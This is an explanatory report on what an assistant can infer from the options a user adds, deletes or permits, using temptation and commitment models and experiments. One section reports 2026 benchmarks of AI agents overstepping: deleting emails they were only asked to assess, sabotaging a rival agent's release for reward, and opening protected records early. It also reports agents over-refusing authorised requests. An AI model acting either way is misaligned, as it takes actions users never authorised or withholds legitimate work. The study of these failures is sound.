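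A mistaken recommendation is cheap when the worst outcome is an unwanted salad. For the office assistant the cost of error is higher. Suppose that on one day in ten there are files worth deleting, and that deleting them is worth 5 to the user. On the other nine days, deleting anything costs the user 50. If the assistant always spots the useless files but wrongly deletes something on a fraction e of the other days, the permission is worth

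0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 50 × e = 0.5 − 45e.

The permission has positive value only if e, the chance that the assistant deletes something on a day when nothing needs deleting, is below 1/90. A user who deliberately permits deletion must therefore expect the assistant to hold back on almost all such days. If the assistant took the permission as encouragement and deleted something on one in ten of them, the permission would be worth minus 4. The more dangerous an option is, the more its value depends on restraint, so an AI should treat permission to use a dangerous option as a reason for care.

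### When a new option is news

A new option can also change what an AI should think of the options it already had. In an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak and picks the salmon. Then the waiter mentions that there are frog legs too, and the diner switches to steak. The diner doesn't want frog legs, but a kitchen that offers them probably has a good cook, who can be trusted with a steak.

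Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, explain this switch as an inference from the menu. Fixed values for salmon and steak cannot explain it. In their version, the diner has learned that salmon is the better choice in cheap restaurants and steak in upscale ones, by 0.7 to 0.3 in each case. The diner should therefore order steak once the chance of being in an upscale restaurant is above one half, regardless of how the frog legs taste.

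Whether frog legs raise that chance enough depends on how much more often upscale restaurants serve them than cheap ones do. Suppose the diner first thinks there is a 30% chance that the restaurant is upscale. If 40% of upscale restaurants and 5% of cheap ones serve frog legs, learning that this one does raises the chance to 77%. If both kinds served them equally often, the diner would learn nothing about which kind this is and should stay with the salmon.

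In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a new option reveals something about the person who offers it. A distant acquaintance invites someone home for tea, and the guest would rather accept than decline. The acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is as good as before, but the guest now prefers to leave because they have learned more about the host.

The diner and the guest receive a menu from somebody else, while Kreps's person picks one for themselves. This difference explains why options that nobody chooses can alter what people do in these examples, despite the apparent conflict with Kreps. Ana learns nothing from adding salad because she already knows why she added it, but her assistant is in the diner's position and may learn a great deal.

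An AI should treat a new option as evidence about its existing options if the person who chose to add it knows something the AI doesn't, and would have been less likely to add it had the circumstances been different. If Ana adds plain broth and dry toast on the same morning, she is probably ill, and the assistant should reconsider tonight's curry even though she left it on the list. If the office user adds an archive folder for old files where there was only a bin, the user probably wants to be able to get files back, which is evidence against deleting them even though the AI still has permission to do so.

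Sen's example applies when the new option comes from a stranger. Suppose a restaurant's website offers Ana's assistant a discount in exchange for her contact list. The assistant should decline, and it should probably order from somewhere else, even if it was about to buy soup there.

Many additions reveal nothing about the user, for the same reason that a vendor's default restriction doesn't. A restaurant's app may automatically add seasonal dishes to Ana's list, and a software update may give the office assistant a new tool. At most, these additions show what the restaurant or the vendor expects its customers to want.

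### Do AI agents treat access as authority?

A user who lets an assistant delete files shows that they expect deletion to be right sometimes, but they haven't asked it to delete anything today. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language model agents respect this difference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but the researchers still count this as a failure because she had asked only for suggestions. They collected 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, and turned them into 286 tasks. In each task, the agent can take the unauthorised step but doesn't need to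 take it to finish the job.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in their instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in the material (17.6%). The overall rate is probably higher than in everyday use, because the tasks were based on cases in which an agent had already gone wrong. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the violations they had specified in advance for each task.

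These results show that agents overstep, but not whether access leads them to. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave agents the same access in every run. Two copies of a model each had to get a software release through a shared system before a deadline. Written instructions assigned each copy its own release, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other's work. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether its list of possible actions included those against the other's work, and whether the list stated what those actions would achieve. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

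| Reward | Actions against the other agent's work | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | Not on the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | On the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | On the list, with their effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative to the other | Not on the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative to the other | On the list | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative to the other | On the list, with their effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

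The agents had the same technical access in every row, so access alone did not make them interfere. They interfered only when someone had listed the action among their options, and mostly when it would also help them win. The pattern may have exceptions, because in an earlier, smaller test in a different setting, one of six models interfered once in ten runs without such a list.

The models that interfered seem to have treated the listed action as a way to win, without asking whether the list gave them permission to take it. In 88% of the cases of interference in the release task, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs. When they explained why, they mostly cited harm and fairness, and much less often the fact that the work belonged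 to another agent. A model that reasons this way might still overstep where it sees no harm, as Emily's agent did.

Agents can't tell access from authority unless someone tells them who has authorised what. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, examined four related open-source programs that connect language models to chats and tools. None of them gave the model a list of what the user was entitled to do. The researchers then wrote 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorised in one version but not in the other. In some pairs, the agent is asked to carry out the tasks in a memo, which comes either from a verified colleague or from an outsider.

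Without information about authority, the two versions of each request looked identical, and the ten models carried out both in 55% of pairs. When the researchers labelled the source of each document and listed what the user could do, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. But they still failed to complete about 37% of the authorised ones. In 22% of the 500 such failures audited, the model refused because the material was sensitive, without mentioning whether the user had the authority to use it.

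Zhao and Lin (2026) found in *DEPUTYBENCH* that newer models also fail in both directions. The agent must check a company's records to find out whether a request is authorised, and some of those records are off limits until it has checked something else. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both the authorised and unauthorised versions of a task correctly 59.8% of the time. It refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same for the opposite reason. It opened a protected record too early in 34.3% of the unauthorised versions, though it took no other kind of prohibited action.

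Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reading of this kind, and 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Zhao and Lin had selected these tasks partly because models found them hard, so they wrote a second set and finalized it before running any model on it. On the 12 tasks in that set with protected records, four models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. When the instructions named the checks to make, without giving the results, all four succeeded at least 97% of the time. So the agents could apply the rules, but they often didn't check whether there was a rule before using an option they had.

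Asking the user may help too. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of task, but the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused it. The simulated user also rejected every unauthorised proposal, which real people who click "allow" by default would not do. *DelegationBench* (2026), a study of when agents should ask before acting, points out that this test measures only overreach. It would not penalise an agent for asking the user too often.

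People who give an AI a new option can also tell it what the option is for. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites publish a short file of rules for visiting agents. A site might let agents post at most ten times an hour, or require them to ask a person before following any link. The file can't stop an agent that ignores it, so it helps only with agents that are willing to comply. Ana could do much the same by writing "on warm days" next to the salad. The assistant would then know when she wants it, which it could not have learned from the addition alone.

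## When does removing an option show a fear of temptation?

Someone who obeys Kreps's first axiom never minds having more options. Ana breaks that axiom if she removes cake from her dinner options on Sunday because she expects to want it on Tuesday. She prefers fewer options because she judges dinner differently on the two days.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods and gives later pleasures less weight. Unless that weight falls at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will usually look wrong later. A naive person doesn't foresee this and keeps abandoning plans, while a sophisticated person foresees it and can remove future options or attach a penalty to them. If that is impossible, the sophisticated person can choose the best plan they will actually carry out. Strotz chose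 to receive his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have used.

Economists later restated the idea for menus by giving every option two numbers. Its *commitment utility*, c, is how good it is when it is the only option, so that nothing tempts. Its *temptation utility*, t, is how strongly it pulls at the moment of choice. Strotz's person always takes the most tempting option at the second stage, and breaks ties in favour of the higher c. Hence

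U(M) = the commitment utility of the most tempting option in M.

Suppose that for Ana, salad has c = 4 and t = 0, while cake has c = 1 and some positive t. A list with only salad is worth 4 to her, but a list with both is worth only 1, because she will order the cake. In this model, she gains from deleting a dish only if she would otherwise have ordered it. Any positive t for cake has the same effect, so adding cake with t = 0.01 lowers the value of the list as much as adding cake with t = 100.

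### Resisting at a cost

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) allows for people who resist temptation but find resisting unpleasant. In its example, someone prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by noon. This person may rank a vegetarian restaurant above one that serves both dishes, and rank that one above a restaurant with only hamburgers. The restaurant with both dishes is better than the hamburger restaurant because the person would manage to order the vegetarian dish there, but worse than the vegetarian restaurant because resisting the hamburger takes effort.

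The theory has four axioms about how a person ranks menus, which may include lotteries. Three adapt standard assumptions about choice under risk: the ranking is complete and consistent, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't change their order. Under the fourth, *set betweenness*, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Ana violates this axiom if she can't predict the weather and so prefers a list with both soup and salad to a list with either one alone. The axiom therefore excludes this preference for flexibility in order to isolate temptation.

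Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when some c and t reproduce it through the formula

U(M) = the highest c(x) + t(x) among all x in M − the highest t(y) among all y in M.

At the second stage, the person picks the option with the highest *consumption utility*, u = c + t. If that option is x, the menu is worth

c(x) − (the highest t in M − t(x)).

The part in brackets is the self-control cost. It is zero when someone takes the most tempting option, and it grows with the strength of the temptation they resist.

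It is easy to check that the formula implies set betweenness:

1. The highest c + t on the combined menu comes from A or from B, and so does the highest t.
2. If both come from the same menu, the combined menu is worth exactly as much as that one.
3. If the highest c + t comes from A and the highest t from B, adding B's options to A has only increased the amount subtracted, so the combined menu is worth no more than A. Adding A's options to B has only increased the first term, so it is worth no less than B.
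4. If they come from the opposite menus, the same argument puts the combined menu's value at or above A's and at or below B's. Since A is at least as good as B, all three values are then equal.

Gul and Pesendorfer also note the only three cases in which someone in this model would never want to shorten any menu. In the first, t is the same for every option, so nothing tempts. In the second, c is the same for every option, so the outcome doesn't matter. In the third, c is a positive affine transformation of t, which means that c equals t multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

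Ana may want to remove an option even if c and t rank the dishes in the same order. Suppose c is 4 for salad, 3 for soup and 1 for cake, while t is 4, 1.5 and 1. The restaurant also sells a surprise box that is equally likely to contain salad or cake, so its c and t are both 2.5. A menu with only soup is worth 3. If the menu also has the box, Ana chooses the box, because its consumption utility (c + t) is 5 and soup's is 4.5. That menu is worth only 2.5, so she would rather remove the box. The condition for never wanting to remove an option is so strict that almost anyone in the model would want to remove something from some menu, so wanting to do so doesn't indicate unusually weak willpower.

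### Deleting what one would never have chosen

If salad has c = 4 and t = 0 and cake has c = 1, the value of having both options depends on how tempting the cake is. Salad alone is worth 4 in every row of the table.

| Temptation utility of cake | What Ana orders from the full list | Self-control cost | Value of the full list | Value if she could never resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
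| 1 | Salad | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Salad | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Cake | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If cake has t = 2, its consumption utility is 3 and salad's is 4. Ana orders the salad, but the effort of resisting cake subtracts 2, so the full list is worth 2. If cake has t = 5, its consumption utility is 6. She orders the cake without trying to resist, and the list is worth 1. Her choice changes at t = 3, where the extra pull of cake equals the amount by which salad is better.

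When t is 2, Ana gains by deleting cake from the list, even though she would never have ordered it. Her order history from before the deletion would show salad every night. An assistant that looked only at that history would see no reason for the deletion and might put cake back as a harmless extra. Ana would be worse off, even though she would still order salad every night.

If Ana deleted cake from this list out of fear of temptation, the assistant can conclude that cake has a lower c and a higher t than salad, but not that cake is bad, because even cake with c = 3.9 would be worth deleting if it were so tempting that resisting it took a lot of effort.

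The deletion also doesn't show that she would have resisted. Suppose cake doesn't tempt her on a third of evenings and she always gives in on the rest. The full list is then worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, the same as when t is 2 and she always resists. Lipman and Pesendorfer report more generally that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a person who never resists but doesn't know in advance how tempted they will be. We can tell the two cases apart only by her second-stage choices, since she never eats the cake if she always resists but eats it two evenings in three if she gives in whenever she is tempted.

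In these models the same person makes both choices, as Ana does when her assistant places the orders she asks for. The following example, in which the assistant chooses, is not taken from a source. Suppose the assistant orders salad unless Ana makes her own request, which she does on a fraction f of evenings. Cake has t = 5 and tempts her only when she makes the choice. The full list is worth 4 × (1 − f) + 1 × f, or 4 − 3f. Without cake it is worth 4, so she gains 3f by deleting cake. If she makes her own request on one evening in a hundred, she gains only 0.03, and the assistant should look for another explanation.

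Fear of temptation is also unlikely to be why the office user won't let the assistant delete files, since the user can still drag any file to the bin.

### More than one temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, only the most tempting option on the menu adds to the effort of self-control. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out ordinary behaviour. A dieter may prefer a menu of only broccoli to one that adds either chocolate cake or potato chips, and may like a menu of all three least. Set betweenness forbids this ranking, because the menu of all three combines the two shorter menus that include a snack and so can't be worse than both.

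Dekel and colleagues give two explanations for the dieter's ranking. In both, c is 3 for the broccoli and 0 for the snacks. Under a craving for salt, t is 6 for the chips, 2 for the broccoli and 0 for the cake. Under a craving for sugar, t is 6 for the cake, 2 for the broccoli and 0 for the chips.

The dieter may not know which craving will come. If the two are equally likely, broccoli with one snack is worth 1.5, because the dieter resists that snack half the time. All three are worth 0, because the dieter always gives in to one of the snacks. Or both cravings may come at once, in which case the strains of resisting them add up. Broccoli with one snack is then worth −1 and all three are worth −5, even though the dieter eats broccoli every time. Dekel and colleagues admit that this second version is odd, because someone who gives in to one snack still suffers the strain of resisting the other.

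Stovall later characterised the simpler case of people who face one temptation at a time but don't know which. A menu's value is the average of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula over the possible temptations, using the same c for each. If cake is equally likely to have t = 2 or t = 5, Ana's full list is worth 1.5. The general formula of Dekel and colleagues allows both complications.

Uncertainty about temptation can also be a reason to add an option. Dekel and colleagues describe a dieter who is stuck with a menu of broccoli and ice cream, and is glad when someone adds low-fat frozen yogurt. Broccoli has c = 6 and t = 0, yogurt has c = 4 and t = 6, and ice cream has c = 0 and t = 8. Half the time the dieter feels no temptation and eats broccoli. Otherwise the dieter eats the yogurt if it is available and the ice cream if it isn't. The menu is worth 3 without yogurt and 4 with it. (The paper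 prints 5 for the longer menu, but its utilities give 4. The longer menu is better either way.) So if Ana adds frozen yogurt, she may see it only as protection against something worse. An assistant that assumed it was a favourite would serve it on evenings when she would happily have eaten broccoli.

A tempting option may change the choice among the others. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a model by Noor and Takeoka in which temptation counts for more when the menu contains something very tempting. In one example, a healthy dish has c = 10 and t = 0, a small dessert has c = 5 and t = 2, and a large dessert has c = −4 and t = 4. Each option's score is its c plus its t multiplied by the highest t on the menu, and the person chooses the option with the highest score. Without the large dessert, the healthy dish scores 10 and the small dessert scores 9. With it, the healthy dish scores 10, the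 small dessert 13 and the large dessert 12. Removing the large dessert therefore changes the person's choice from the small dessert to the healthy dish, even though they never eat the large one.

### Temptation against flexibility

Ana may be afraid of temptation and also unsure what will be best. Temptation is a reason to shorten the list, but uncertainty about her goals is a reason to lengthen it. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

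Suppose that salad always has c = 4, while cake has c = 1 on ordinary days and c = 10 on the fraction p of days when there is something to celebrate. Cake's t is always 5. If Ana keeps cake on the list, she eats it every day, and the list is worth 1 on ordinary days and 10 on special ones, or 1 + 9p on average. Salad alone is worth 4, so she should delete cake if p is below one third and keep it otherwise. At p = 0.5 she keeps it, even though she expects to give in on every ordinary day. An assistant that sees her keep cake therefore can't conclude that it doesn't tempt her, only that her wish to have it on special days outweighed her fear of temptation.

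Stovall shows how hard it is to distinguish temptation from uncertainty about one's goals. Dekel and colleagues deliberately assumed that people are sure of their goals. If we drop that assumption but keep the two stages, the resulting model fits every ranking of menus that a much more general formula fits, including rankings that have nothing to do with temptation. Assuming that someone is both tempted and unsure therefore rules out no rankings beyond those the general formula already excludes.

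Adding a third stage helps, because people often learn what they need before the temptation arrives. Stovall's example is the advice to freeze a credit card in a block of ice. The card takes hours to thaw, so its owner has to decide at home whether to use it. Cutting up the card would also prevent overspending, but it would rule out a purchase that turned out to be necessary, so someone who would rather freeze the card wants flexibility. Carrying the card in a wallet would leave the decision until its owner is in the shop, so someone who prefers freezing it to carrying it fears temptation.

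Ana could do the same if the assistant let her settle the list at noon, when she knows whether there is anything to celebrate but isn't hungry yet. At p = 0.1, keeping cake is worth 1.9, deleting it is worth 4, and deciding at noon is worth 4.6. If she chooses the noon deadline, the assistant learns about both motives at once.

A partial limit is another compromise. Dean describes a model by Amador, Werning and Angeletos of someone who is too eager to spend but may also have a real need for money. The best rule always makes everyone whose need is above some level spend the same amount. Under a further condition on how needs vary, the best rule is a minimum amount to save, with complete freedom above it. By analogy, if Ana limits herself to two desserts a week, she probably thinks dessert is sometimes right but that she would otherwise order it too often.

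### Other reasons for a shorter list

People who feel no temptation may also want fewer options, for example to avoid regret. Lipman and Pesendorfer summarise a model by Sarver in which people choose before they know their own tastes, and afterwards feel regret in proportion to how much better they could have done. Suppose salad is always worth 4 to Ana, while cake is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, depending on her mood. If she discovers her mood only after eating, she orders salad, because cake is worth only 3 on average. But half the time she finds out that cake would have been better by 2. If her regret is as large as the missed gain, it averages 1, so the full list is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Salad alone is still worth 4, since she can't regret passing up a dish that wasn't available.

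Here too Ana deletes a dish she wouldn't have ordered, so such a deletion isn't by itself evidence of temptation. But Sarver's person doesn't struggle while ordering. They choose exactly what they would have committed to beforehand, and feel the discomfort later.

The effort of thinking could also explain why someone removes an option, but only in limited cases. In a model by Ergin and Sarver, also summarised by Lipman and Pesendorfer, a person can make an effort to learn more about their tastes before choosing. If the effort of discovering her mood took 0.5 off the value of Ana's meal, the full list would be worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it took off 1.5, she wouldn't bother, and would order salad, which is worth 4. A longer list is never worse in this model, because she can ignore the extra dishes. Effort gives her a reason to delete cake only if she can't avoid thinking about the choice when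 cake is on the list. The full list would then be worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, less than the 4 she gets from salad alone.

Shame works like temptation but can push people towards virtue. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which people could take $9 privately or divide $10 between themselves and someone who would know about the division. Of 40 participants, 11 took the $9, although they could have chosen to divide the $10 and kept it all. Two of the 11 had intended to give nothing, so they gave up a dollar to avoid being seen refusing to share.

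Dillenberger and Sadowski explain such behaviour with a model close to Gul and Pesendorfer's, in which t is higher for more generous choices. Suppose Ana's restaurant app asks for a donation with each order. If refusing has c = 4 and t = 0, and donating has c = 1 and t = 2, the numbers are the same as for salad and cake. She would refuse every time, but feel bad enough about it to switch the question off. An assistant that treated every removed option as a vice would wrongly conclude that Ana sees donating as one.

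Guilt can even lead people to remove the best option. Lipman and Pesendorfer discuss a model by Kopylov in which a menu loses value in proportion to the highest c on it, as though the person blamed themselves for falling short of it. Suppose the loss is half of that c and cake has t = 5. Salad alone is then worth 2, cake alone 0.5, and both together −1. Ana would most like to delete the cake. If she can't, perhaps because she shares the list with her family, she would rather delete the salad than be reminded every night of what she should be eating. An assistant that took the deletion at face value would wrongly conclude that she dislikes salad.

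Some of these motives weaken when the AI chooses. That is this report's inference, since the models only cover people choosing for themselves. Ana doesn't have to think about a list that only the assistant reads, and she doesn't have to refuse a donation if the assistant does it for her. She may still feel regret, because she can learn afterwards that the assistant passed over something better.

### When the first stage is tempted too

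All of these accounts assume that Ana isn't tempted while she edits the list. Noor (2010), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, objects that the choice of list can be tempting too. If the thought of cake on Tuesday already appeals to Ana on Sunday, she may be unable to bring herself to delete it. Gul and Pesendorfer's test would then wrongly suggest that cake doesn't tempt her, and perhaps even that it is better than salad. Asking her a day earlier which lists she would like to choose between on Sunday doesn't solve the problem, because a choice that leads to cake can be tempting no matter how many steps away the cake is.

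Noor proposes looking at choices whose consequences are far in the future. The longer a person must wait for what they choose, the less temptation should affect the choice, so choices about the very distant future approach the person's considered view. Strotz had suggested something similar for public policy. He would trust people to bind themselves as long as the arrangement didn't start for a couple of years.

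By this reasoning, an assistant should give more weight to Ana's choices about next month's dinners than to her choices about tonight's. But Noor's method needs a stable setting. If Ana expects her tastes to change, her choices about later dinners will also reflect her guesses about those changes. She may want a dish on next month's list only in case her tastes change.

Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, describe a person who is resolved at first, weakens in a middle stage of doubt, and finally faces the temptation. A compulsive gambler may think seeing a film is better than gambling heavily, and would choose the cinema if those were the only options. But a casino also offers the chance to play a little or just watch, so the gambler goes there intending to do that, then gambles heavily as usual. This breaks set betweenness, because the person ranks a menu containing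 both a good option and a temptation above the good option alone.

In one version of the model, the doubting person ranks menus by their value in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula plus λ times the highest t on the menu, where λ measures how much future temptation sways them. If cake has t = 5, salad alone still scores 4 for Ana, and the full list scores 1 + 5λ. If λ is above 0.6, she keeps the cake on the list. The more future temptation sways her when she edits the list, the less likely she is to delete the dish that tempts her most.

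Ana may leave cake on the list for several reasons. Cake may not tempt her, or she may want it available for special occasions. She may also naively expect to order salad, or she may already have been tempted when she looked at the list. The assistant therefore learns much less about whether she fears temptation when she keeps cake on the list than when she deletes it.

Kopylov and Noor's model also explains commitments that people break. In the models of Strotz and of Gul and Pesendorfer, a sophisticated person would never agree to a penalty and then incur it. Dean attributes broken commitments to people underestimating temptation. In one of his examples, someone agrees to pay $2 if they eat a burger, expects this to deter them, and then eats the burger and pays.

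In Kopylov and Noor's model, a penalty can be worthwhile even if the person foresees paying it. They describe someone who is tempted to stay on the couch and sets a penalty for anything less than a full workout at the gym. The penalty gets the person to the gym. The person exercises only a little and has to pay the penalty, but is still better off than if they had stayed on the couch. An assistant that saw Ana pay such a penalty every week might wrongly advise her to cancel it.

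The same model can explain bans that seem too broad. Kopylov and Noor describe a smoker for whom one cigarette with the morning coffee is worth 30, none is worth 20, and a whole pack is worth 0. With a pack in the house, the smoker will finish it. A penalty for smoking the whole pack doesn't help, because the prospect of the single cigarette still leads the smoker to buy a pack. A large enough penalty on any smoking stops the purchase, and the smoker gets 20. The ban therefore covers even the single cigarette, which the smoker thinks is the best option when resolved. If Ana deletes every dessert on the list, she may still believe that a small one on Fridays would be better than none.

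## How often do people's restrictions on themselves reflect a self-control problem?

The theories of temptation explain why Ana might delete a dish she loves, but not how likely that is. An assistant that sees a deletion needs a prior probability for each explanation, and the best evidence comes from experiments in which people could restrict their own later choices. Many people in these experiments wanted to remove a temptation. But those who restricted themselves were often not the ones who gave in to temptation, and some seem to have chosen the restriction by mistake.

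### Removing a temptation one would have resisted

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people may remove an option they would have resisted. Such people are hard to identify in everyday life, because once someone has removed cake from their options, we can't observe whether they would have resisted it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, got around this by sometimes leaving an option available after people had asked to remove it.

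The 120 participants had to watch a number that changed every second and enter it at each of five prompts over 45 minutes, for $2 per prompt. Beforehand, everyone had written down an incredible event from their life, and an assistant had picked the most entertaining story. Participants who read it during the task gave up the pay for one prompt. They ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and deciding during the task. A lottery then assigned each participant a menu. Half the time, they got to decide during the task regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, the menus they had ranked higher were more likely to be drawn.

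Someone who expects to resist reading the story, but would rather not have to resist, ranks having no access to it first, having the choice second and having to read it last. Of the 120 participants, 43 (35.8%) gave this ranking, compared with the 7.7% that random answers would produce. The share fell to 23.3% when Toussaert counted only preferences for which participants said they would give up a little money or time. Just 2.5% ranked the menus as Strotz's person would, for whom having the choice is no better than having to read the story.

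The 43 participants predicted their own behaviour well. When Toussaert offered them money for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do, all but one guessed that this person would not read the story. The lottery gave 27 of them the choice, and only one read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants. Those who were curious about the story would pay more to remove it (20 cents on average, against 7 cents), but those who thought they might read it would not pay more. This suggests that they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting. The direct evidence of that effort is weaker. 52% of people without access answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice, but the difference is only marginally significant after controlling for their preferences.

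Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, used the same three menus to study the temptation to learn something of no practical use. The 662 participants, adults in the United States, could claim a $4 bonus. For 15% of them, claiming it would reduce a donation to charity by $15, but participants didn't know whether they were in that group. Nearly all took the money. A day or two later, they could pay up to $1 to open a virtual envelope and learn about the consequences, which they could no longer change. In the first session, they had ranked having no envelope, having it opened automatically, and deciding on the day. A strict preference counted only if they confirmed it by doing a short task.

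Forty-nine percent of participants preferred having no envelope to deciding whether to open one, and also to having one opened. Of these, 43% would also pay to have no envelope. When Roy-Chowdhury made some of them decide anyway, about 3% opened the envelope.

The table compares the rankings in the two experiments. "The temptation" means getting the story or the information for certain. Some less common rankings are omitted.

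| Ranking of the menus | Story, as stated | Story, counting only what people would pay for | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal best, then having the choice, then the temptation | 36% | 23% | 38% |
| Removal best, with the choice no better than the temptation | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| Having the choice best | 34% | 17% | 18% |
| Removal and the choice equally good, both better than the temptation | 9% | 30% | 8% |

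The 49% probably overstates temptation in the ordinary sense. One participant wanted to remove the envelope to forget feeling bad about taking the bonus, a motive closer to guilt than to craving. Roy-Chowdhury also found that people who had offered more money to avoid the choice took longer to turn the envelope down, and treats this time as a measure of self-control. But the slowest groups had wanted to keep their options open, so a long pause can also indicate uncertainty.

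In the last row, 30% of people didn't care whether the story was available, as long as they didn't have to read it. If removing it takes no effort, some of them will remove it anyway. A deletion that took Ana some trouble is therefore better evidence of temptation than one she made while tidying her list.

These percentages also measure how often people remove something that the experimenter chose because it was tempting, but the assistant needs to know how often a deleted dish was tempting. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ana's list has 30 dishes. Three tempt her, and she deletes each with probability 0.4. She dislikes nine others and deletes each with probability 0.2, because the assistant might order them. She keeps the other 18. On average she deletes 1.2 tempting dishes and 1.8 disliked ones, so temptation explains 40% of her deletions. If she disliked only three dishes, it would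 explain two thirds.

### The people who commit may not be the ones who give in

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied a situation much closer to Ana's. They ran a free grocery delivery service for 389 customers of two shops in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them it was an experiment. Customers ordered $10 worth of food from a list of 20 items, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the order and unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items for others on the list.

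When customers had no chance to commit in advance, 46% swapped something at least once. The swaps changed the proportion of fruit and vegetables in 112 deliveries, and in 96 of these the customer ended up with less. For a later delivery, customers could give up the chance to swap, and 53% did. But those who had swapped before were less likely to give it up (44%) than those who had not (60%).

By Bayes' theorem, learning that a customer has committed therefore lowers the probability that they are a swapper from 46% to about 38%. An assistant that took commitment as a sign of past lapses would draw the opposite of the right conclusion about these customers. Most of those who committed would have stuck to their orders anyway, and offering commitment had no detectable effect on the food people ended up with.

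Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. The customers who committed could also resemble Toussaert's participants, who could resist temptation but preferred not to have to, or they may have been happy with their order and seen no need to swap. In Chicago, the researchers asked whether the delivery person should bring extra items, so some customers may have declined out of politeness. In Los Angeles, they told customers that either answer was fine, but the negative relationship remained.

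The overall commitment rate was 34% in Chicago and 78% in Los Angeles. Los Angeles customers were asked right after ordering, whereas Chicago customers were asked a few days before delivery. The two groups of customers also differed, so timing may not fully explain the gap. Still, an assistant that based its prior on one city would be badly wrong in the other.

Several earlier experiments found the opposite, that inconsistent people were slightly more likely to commit, but the relationship was weak. In one of them, according to Sadoff and colleagues, inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in demand for commitment. So in either case, a person's decision to commit is a poor guide to how often they give in.

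### Commitments made by mistake

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they made a minimum number of gym visits over the next four weeks. A person without a self-control problem gains nothing from the condition and risks losing the money. Yet 64% of members chose the conditional $80 when it required at least 8 visits, 49% when it required 12, and 32% when it required 16.

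About half of the members took a contract to go more, but they may not all have known they needed a push. The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. It is hard to see why so many people would need help to stay away from a gym. Members who took a contract to go more were also more likely to take one to go less.

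Carrera and colleagues explain this with random errors in how people value an offer. If taking the $80 outright is only slightly better for someone, a small error can lead them to choose the conditional payment instead. People who make larger errors will accept more contracts of both kinds, which would account for the correlation. The researchers checked whether members had confused the two contracts or weren't taking the questions seriously, and ruled out both.

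If everyone who agreed to go less was mistaken, and mistakes were just as common among contracts to go more, then by a rough calculation mistakes would account for over half the take-up of the 12-visit contract. The true share could be lower, because some members may have had a good reason to cut down.

Take-up was also unrelated to the researchers' separate estimates of members' actual and perceived self-control problems. The researchers told some members how often they had been to the gym and that people there tended to overestimate their future visits. Fewer of these members took contracts to go more. If the contracts appealed mainly to people who knew they had self-control problems, this information should have increased take-up.

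### Why tempted people may leave their options open

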